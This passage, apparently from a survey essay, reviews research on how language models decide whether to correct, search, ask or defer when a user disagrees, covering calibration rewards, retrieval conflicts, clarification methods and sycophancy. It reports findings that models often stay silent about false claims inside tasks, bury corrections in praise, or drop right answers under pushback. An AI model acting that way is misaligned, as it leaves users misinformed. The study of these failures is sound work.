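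| Excel | Yes, but with no notice | Not always | Only by marking cells as text first | Retyping the name triggered the same rule |
| 737 MAX before the redesign | They saw the effect but not the cause | Only for a few seconds at a time with the switch | No, and the software ignored the second sensor | It reset the system, which then acted again |

A biologist could easily have restored *SEPT2* on the day Excel changed it, but a reader who downloaded the file five years later might have had no way to recover the name. On the 737 MAX, the crew noticed at once and had very little time. An assistant that edits a large project can create both problems, because the developer may miss the change at first and then build other work on it.

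The mathematical models of assistance recommend treating a user's resistance as evidence that the system might be wrong, but none of these systems did. Excel and the original MCAS had no way to do so. The language models could read what the user wrote, but in the date disputes they mostly found another explanation for it. Boeing's redesign limits what MCAS can do, so the pilots can keep control of the aircraft even if the software is still wrong. The software doesn't have to work out why a pilot is resisting.

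## Trials of ways to decide when to correct, check, ask or defer

A language model whose memory conflicts with what a user says can insist, think again, search the web, ask a question or accept the user's word. Researchers have tested methods for deciding when to do each of these, though mostly one at a time, and few of the trials included both users who were right and users who were wrong.

### Rewarding honest confidence

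The cost rule for corrections needs the chance that the assistant is right, so an assistant can apply it only if it can estimate that chance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do so with a method they call RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence figure, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right. Stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.40. In general, an honest figure of p earns p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

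Some penalties for misplaced confidence lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model would earn about −0.19 for an answer it honestly rates at 50%, but 0 for a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, so it could gain by giving wrong answers on purpose.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with short texts, some of which lacked the facts needed to answer them. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers.

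| Questions | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Ordinary | 63.0% | 37 points |
| Same kind as in training | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points |
| Six other sets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 points |

The gain is large and hardly affects accuracy, but much of it disappears on unfamiliar questions. If the remaining 21 points were all overconfidence, answers given with 95% confidence would be right 74% of the time. If a user who is right 90% of the time disagreed with one of those answers on a question with two possible answers, the model would estimate a 68% chance that it was right, but the true chance would be 24%.

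Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the six other sets, the RLCR model gave the right answer higher confidence about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Its replies were also longer, at 249 tokens against 92 on the training questions, mostly because it wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Without that analysis, its replies were 113 tokens long, and its calibration error rose from 3 points to 9.

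Like the reward in SMART, this one does not increase just because the model disagrees, so training on it should not teach a model to dismiss users, though the experiments did not include any users.

### Weighing each remembered fact against a text

A second kind of gate compares the model's confidence in its memory with the reliability of what it has just read. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why a fixed preference for either source does badly. They gave models the same questions with correct facts, with a fact missing, with wrong facts, or with correct and wrong facts together. The score is the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, with declined questions counting as zero. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that rely on the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when those facts were correct and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong.

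The size of the disagreement doesn't help either. One existing method, AdaCAD, gives a text more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. A text changes them just as much when it corrects an error as when it introduces one. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer by itself, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time when the text was wrong, compared with 20% for the same model reading the text without AdaCAD.

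Pham and Tran's own system first asks the model what it knows about the question, once normally and five times with some randomness. Facts that recur count for more, and a small trained network turns this and other signs into a confidence for each fact. A classifier then gives each candidate answer a probability. The developer states how often texts of this kind are right, π, and the system adjusts any answer that came from the text:

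new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of right texts in the training data, 25%. Suppose the classifier gives the text's answer a 50% chance of being right. If the developer expects 75% of texts to be right, the odds rise ninefold and the chance becomes 90%. If the developer expects only 10% to be right, the chance falls to 25%. The system answers only when its best candidate has a chance above 50%.

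On the researchers' own test, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing method. When the text was wrong but Qwen's stored knowledge was right, attaching the recalled facts raised accuracy from 8.2% with an ordinary reading to 67.0%. Each question took about five seconds, which is typical of methods that call a model several times.

The results were weaker elsewhere. In a test where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the Llama version scored −29.1, which was better than most rivals but worse than the −9.5 scored by a method that ignored the documents. The classifier was also overconfident in that test. On average, it gave answers a 49% chance of being right, but only 18% were. On questions about housing law, most of which Qwen got wrong by itself, the system scored 2.0, while an ordinary reading of the text scored 11.4.

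If the text were a user's statement, π would represent the user's accuracy on the subject. Pham and Tran tested this on documents and databases, so whether it works with people is unknown.

### Why a confidence gate misses confident errors

A gate can improve a result only by intervening where the model would have been wrong, as *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes about agents. This also limits what the experiments can show. In one of the paper's tests, the gate could reach only four errors, but a statistically significant result required six changed outcomes. On 60 school mathematics problems, three of the gates never replaced an answer.

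The gate also has to detect errors, and outdated beliefs are hard to detect by confidence. For example, if the model is 95% sure who holds each of 100 offices but about a third have changed hands, no threshold can separate the 67 right answers from the 33 wrong ones, because all 100 have the same confidence.

Recalibration would lower every figure to 67%, which is still useful. When a user who is right 98% of the time disagrees, the model would correctly put its own chance of being right at 4%. But when a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees, it would put that chance at about 58% and keep its answer. If it discussed all 100 offices with such users, it would wrongly correct the user on about 20 of them.

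Several studies confirm that confident errors are common. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models usually show low uncertainty when an error comes from wrong stored knowledge, so methods that look for uncertainty tend to miss these errors. *HACK* (2025) reports that models are highly certain of many hallucinations even when they have the correct information. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol judged whether other texts contained hallucinations, and its mistakes were most frequent in its highest confidence band.

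Teaching models to admit ignorance doesn't remove these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that as models decline more of the questions they are unsure of, the remaining errors are mostly confident ones.

Even a fairly good error detector may not be enough. Lee used a classifier to decide where to steer Qwen3-4B. The classifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time, but the steering produced almost no improvement.

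### Giving the model room to reconsider

When a user objects, a model can work through the question again instead of relying on its first estimate. In Lee's tests with bare challenges, Qwen3-4B corrected far more of its wrong answers to general-knowledge questions when allowed longer replies, and abandoned only a few more of its right ones. If users objected to right and wrong answers equally often, it would end up right after 65% of objections with a reply limit of 1,024 tokens, and 52% with a limit of 96.

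Lee found a similar pattern on school science questions and with OLMo-2-7B, a model from a different developer.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, science | 96 tokens | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 1,024 tokens | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, general | 256 tokens | 27.3% | 16.9% | +1.2 points |
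| OLMo-2-7B, general | 1,024 tokens | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, science | 1,024 tokens | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 points |

The changes for OLMo-2 are small enough to be due to chance, but its last row still illustrates the break-even rule. With the two rates in that row, objections raise accuracy only if the model starts below about 74%, and it started at 76.6%.

A reply that is cut off can be worse than either a short or a complete one. Even with the longer limit, about 6% of Qwen3-4B's replies were cut off, and in those it abandoned 38.7% of its right answers, compared with 12.4% in complete replies. Harder questions may have caused both the long replies and the changed answers. Instructing the model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference, at least with short replies.

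The method adds only a few hundred tokens per objection, with a median of about 400 for Qwen3-4B, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

### Searching before insisting

A search can correct a model's confident mistake if something prompts the model to search. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 questions about news from after their training and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for 39 of the 191 news questions it completed and got 38 of those right. For 90 of the rest, it replied that it lacked the information, although it could have searched for it.

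This good judgement came partly from the wording of the questions. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent". The researchers scored each model by the share of questions for which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share for which it neither searched nor had a sound answer. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with such a cue and under 0.6 on questions without one. A request for help with a letter to Governor Shapiro has no such cue. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may search more readily.

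Developers can require a model to search based on the topic of a request instead of how unsure the model is. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions that its researchers extracted from OpenAI's o4-mini. The instructions require the model to search for anything to do with current politics or sport, even as a step in another task. If a user wants a picture of the current president, for example, the model must first search for who that is. Such a rule would apply to the letter-writer's request however confident the assistant was about Wolf.

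*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tests how well a search corrects a model's outdated beliefs. The researchers collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training and asked the models whether a statement was accurate, using either the current fact or the old one. This covers people who are right as well as people who are out of date. Without a search, the models judged 46% to 58% of the statements correctly, leaving out those they said they couldn't verify. With a fixed set of search results, they judged 77% to 94% correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, reached 97.5% with OpenAI's own search.

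Many of the remaining errors came from models reading too little of what they found. On August 8, 2026, Luna searched for the head of PayPal, opened none of the pages it found, and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss held the job, which Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Across the models, 6.4% of answers based only on the short extracts in the search results were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers for which the model opened a page and cited it.

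The researchers put the page directly into the prompt to test whether access to it made the difference. Of 50 claims about athletes' former clubs, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 when it had to find the page and none when it already had it. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the count fell only from 16 to 8. When Qwen3-8B failed, its internal signals were stronger for the new club in some earlier layers, but stronger for the old club in the final layers.

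Conflicting pages can also cause errors. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on deliberately hard questions about changing facts. A search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70%. The best models' remaining failures came mainly from distraction, meaning they could answer from the right pages alone but not when other pages were included. Always choosing the newest page isn't safe, because it may answer a slightly different question, such as who holds the US record rather than the world record.

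A wrong answer in the conversation can also make a search agent less accurate. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the models received all the evidence they needed, but some also saw a wrong answer. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 points for gpt-oss. When the assistant had confidently stated the wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points. A developer could avoid both effects by running the search in a fresh conversation that includes the question but not the user's or the assistant's answer.

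Searching again is a poor fallback. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) found that repeated searches rarely recovered from an early failure, and that access to search made models overconfident. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tested tools that sometimes returned false information. Repeating the query to verify the result helped Qwen2.5-7B on questions it could already answer from memory, but made no difference or did harm on the others. A model that knows something about the subject can recognise a bad result, but a user with newer information especially needs the check when the model knows little about the subject.

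Searching for everything takes time and money. It also makes models worse at responding that a question has no answer, unless the search results show that it has none, according to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026).

### Asking when several answers are plausible

No website can settle which of two colleagues a user means by "Alex". For such cases, *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that decides when a robot should ask the person who gave it an order. It relies on conformal prediction, which sets the threshold for asking from past cases:

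1. Collect, say, 99 cases with a known right action, and record the probability that the model gave to that action in each.
2. To succeed 90% of the time, find the figure that 90 of those 99 probabilities reach. Suppose it is 15%.
3. In a new case, keep every option to which the model gives at least 15%.
4. Act if only one option remains, and otherwise ask.

If the new cases resemble the old ones, the options kept will include the right one at least 90% of the time. In trials with simulated and real robots, KnowNo reached the success rates that its users chose and needed 10% to 24% less human help than methods without such a guarantee.

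An assistant that gives Alex Chen a 60% chance and Alex Brown 30% would ask which one the user means, but one that gives Wolf 97% and Shapiro 2% would not, because only Wolf passes the threshold. The guarantee covers only the average over all cases, so an assistant could be wrong about every recent change of office and still meet a 90% target if such questions were rare. If the 99 past cases all predate the changes, the new cases don't resemble them and the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee also assumes that the person gives the right answer when asked.

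*Conf-Gen* (2026) extends the idea to chatbots that receive ambiguous questions. The developer sets how often the chatbot must have asked enough clarifying questions before it answers, and the chatbot asks more of them when that target is higher.

Other methods decide what to ask as well as when to ask it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant lists possible meanings of a request, simulates a user who has each meaning in mind, and predicts the reply to each possible question. It can then pick the question it expects to learn the most from. If the list omits the true meaning, that question may be about the wrong thing. Milli and colleagues' robot had a test for that kind of gap in its model, and an assistant could use a similar one by checking for replies that fit none of its predictions.

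Training can also teach a model when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a model that asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was necessary 84% of the time.

Leading models without such training ask much less. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had AI agents carry out computer tasks for simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model asked in more than 5%. Of all 609 questions, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and such questions can annoy the user without telling the assistant anything new. Among attempts at the same task, those with a question had better results than those without for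 four models and worse results for five.

### Corrections that users miss or never receive

All these gates decide whether the assistant should speak up, but a cautious assistant may do so too gently for the user to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines this in seven models and five languages, using prompts written as if by students and professors looking for sources on a false statement. The models pushed back in 65.3% of replies, and 29.4% of all replies mixed pushback with praise or agreement. Replies in English used phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" for a claim that is wrong.

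The researchers then showed replies to 300 people, who rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading. The replies averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback. English speakers rated the statement as inaccurate 28.7% of the time after an indirect correction without praise, and 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation. German speakers' figures were nearly the same. For Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by an indirect correction had a significant effect, so explicit refutation may not work best for everyone.

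These people were wrong and needed to notice the correction. When the user is right, the same vagueness probably protects them somewhat, because a wrong correction should also change fewer minds if it is indirect.

The researchers also tried starting each reply with "Wait a minute". This made the models push back more often, in some cases as often as when a user directly asked whether the statement was true. But some of the extra pushback was against true statements.

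An assistant may also stay silent about an error it can detect. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented 300 false claims alone and then inside ordinary tasks, such as a student's request for help with a thesis.

| Model | Corrected the claim alone | Also corrected it inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
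| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The task wording discouraged unrequested comments, so the models were sometimes silent because they were following instructions. Each claim also had up to ten task wordings, and the models typically took one to four tries to go along with the claim. The rates probably overstate how often a model would stay silent after a single request.

Qwen3.5-9B's internal representation of the false claim was almost the same in both conditions, and the model assigned the false words nearly the same probability. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error but the task steers its reply towards compliance.

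Qwen3.5-9B had complied with 134 requests without correcting the false claims in them. An instruction to check facts produced a correction in 20.5% of these requests. Steering the model's internal activity produced one in 58.2%, but lowered its accuracy on a reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%. Amplifying the signal from the suspicious words produced one in 32.8% and raised the reasoning score to 86.7%. Every request contained a false claim, so the trial didn't measure how often these methods would make the model correct a user who was right, which was a side effect of Buchan's steering against sycophancy.

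### Comparing the gates for both kinds of user

The next table assumes that the user and the assistant disagree and that one of them is right.

| Gate | The user is right | The user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained confidence | Prevents a wrong correction if the assistant is unsure, but not if it is confidently outdated | Lets the assistant hold firm where its confidence is well founded |
| Memory weighed against a text | Accepts a true text more readily if the developer expects such texts to be right | Rejects a false text if the model knows the answer |
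| Room to reason | Corrected 34% to 50% of wrong answers in Lee's tests | Abandoned 4% to 20% of right answers |
| Search | Repairs most outdated beliefs if the model searches and reads the page | Finds evidence against the user, but an insistent user can still sway the model |
| A question to the user | Lets the user supply the missing fact | May only bring back the user's mistake |
| Gentle wording | Probably talks fewer people out of a true belief | Leaves more people with a false one |

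Asking users works best for questions about their goals, since they normally know what they want. For public facts, a search is better for both kinds of user because it adds evidence that doesn't depend on the user's or the model's memory. But an overconfident model may never decide to search.

The assistant could search only when the user disagrees with it. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and the user 98%, this would take 116 searches per 1,000 two-answer questions and give the assistant a chance to catch 98 of its 100 errors. If the user is right 60% of the time, they would disagree on 420 questions, and the assistant would be wrong on only 60 of those, but many of the other searches would help it correct the user.

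None of these trials tested that trigger. It would also require the assistant to recognise a disagreement that nobody has stated, as when the letter-writer disagreed with it just by typing "Shapiro". The assistant would have to search before making any edit, because a user can't object to a change they never see.
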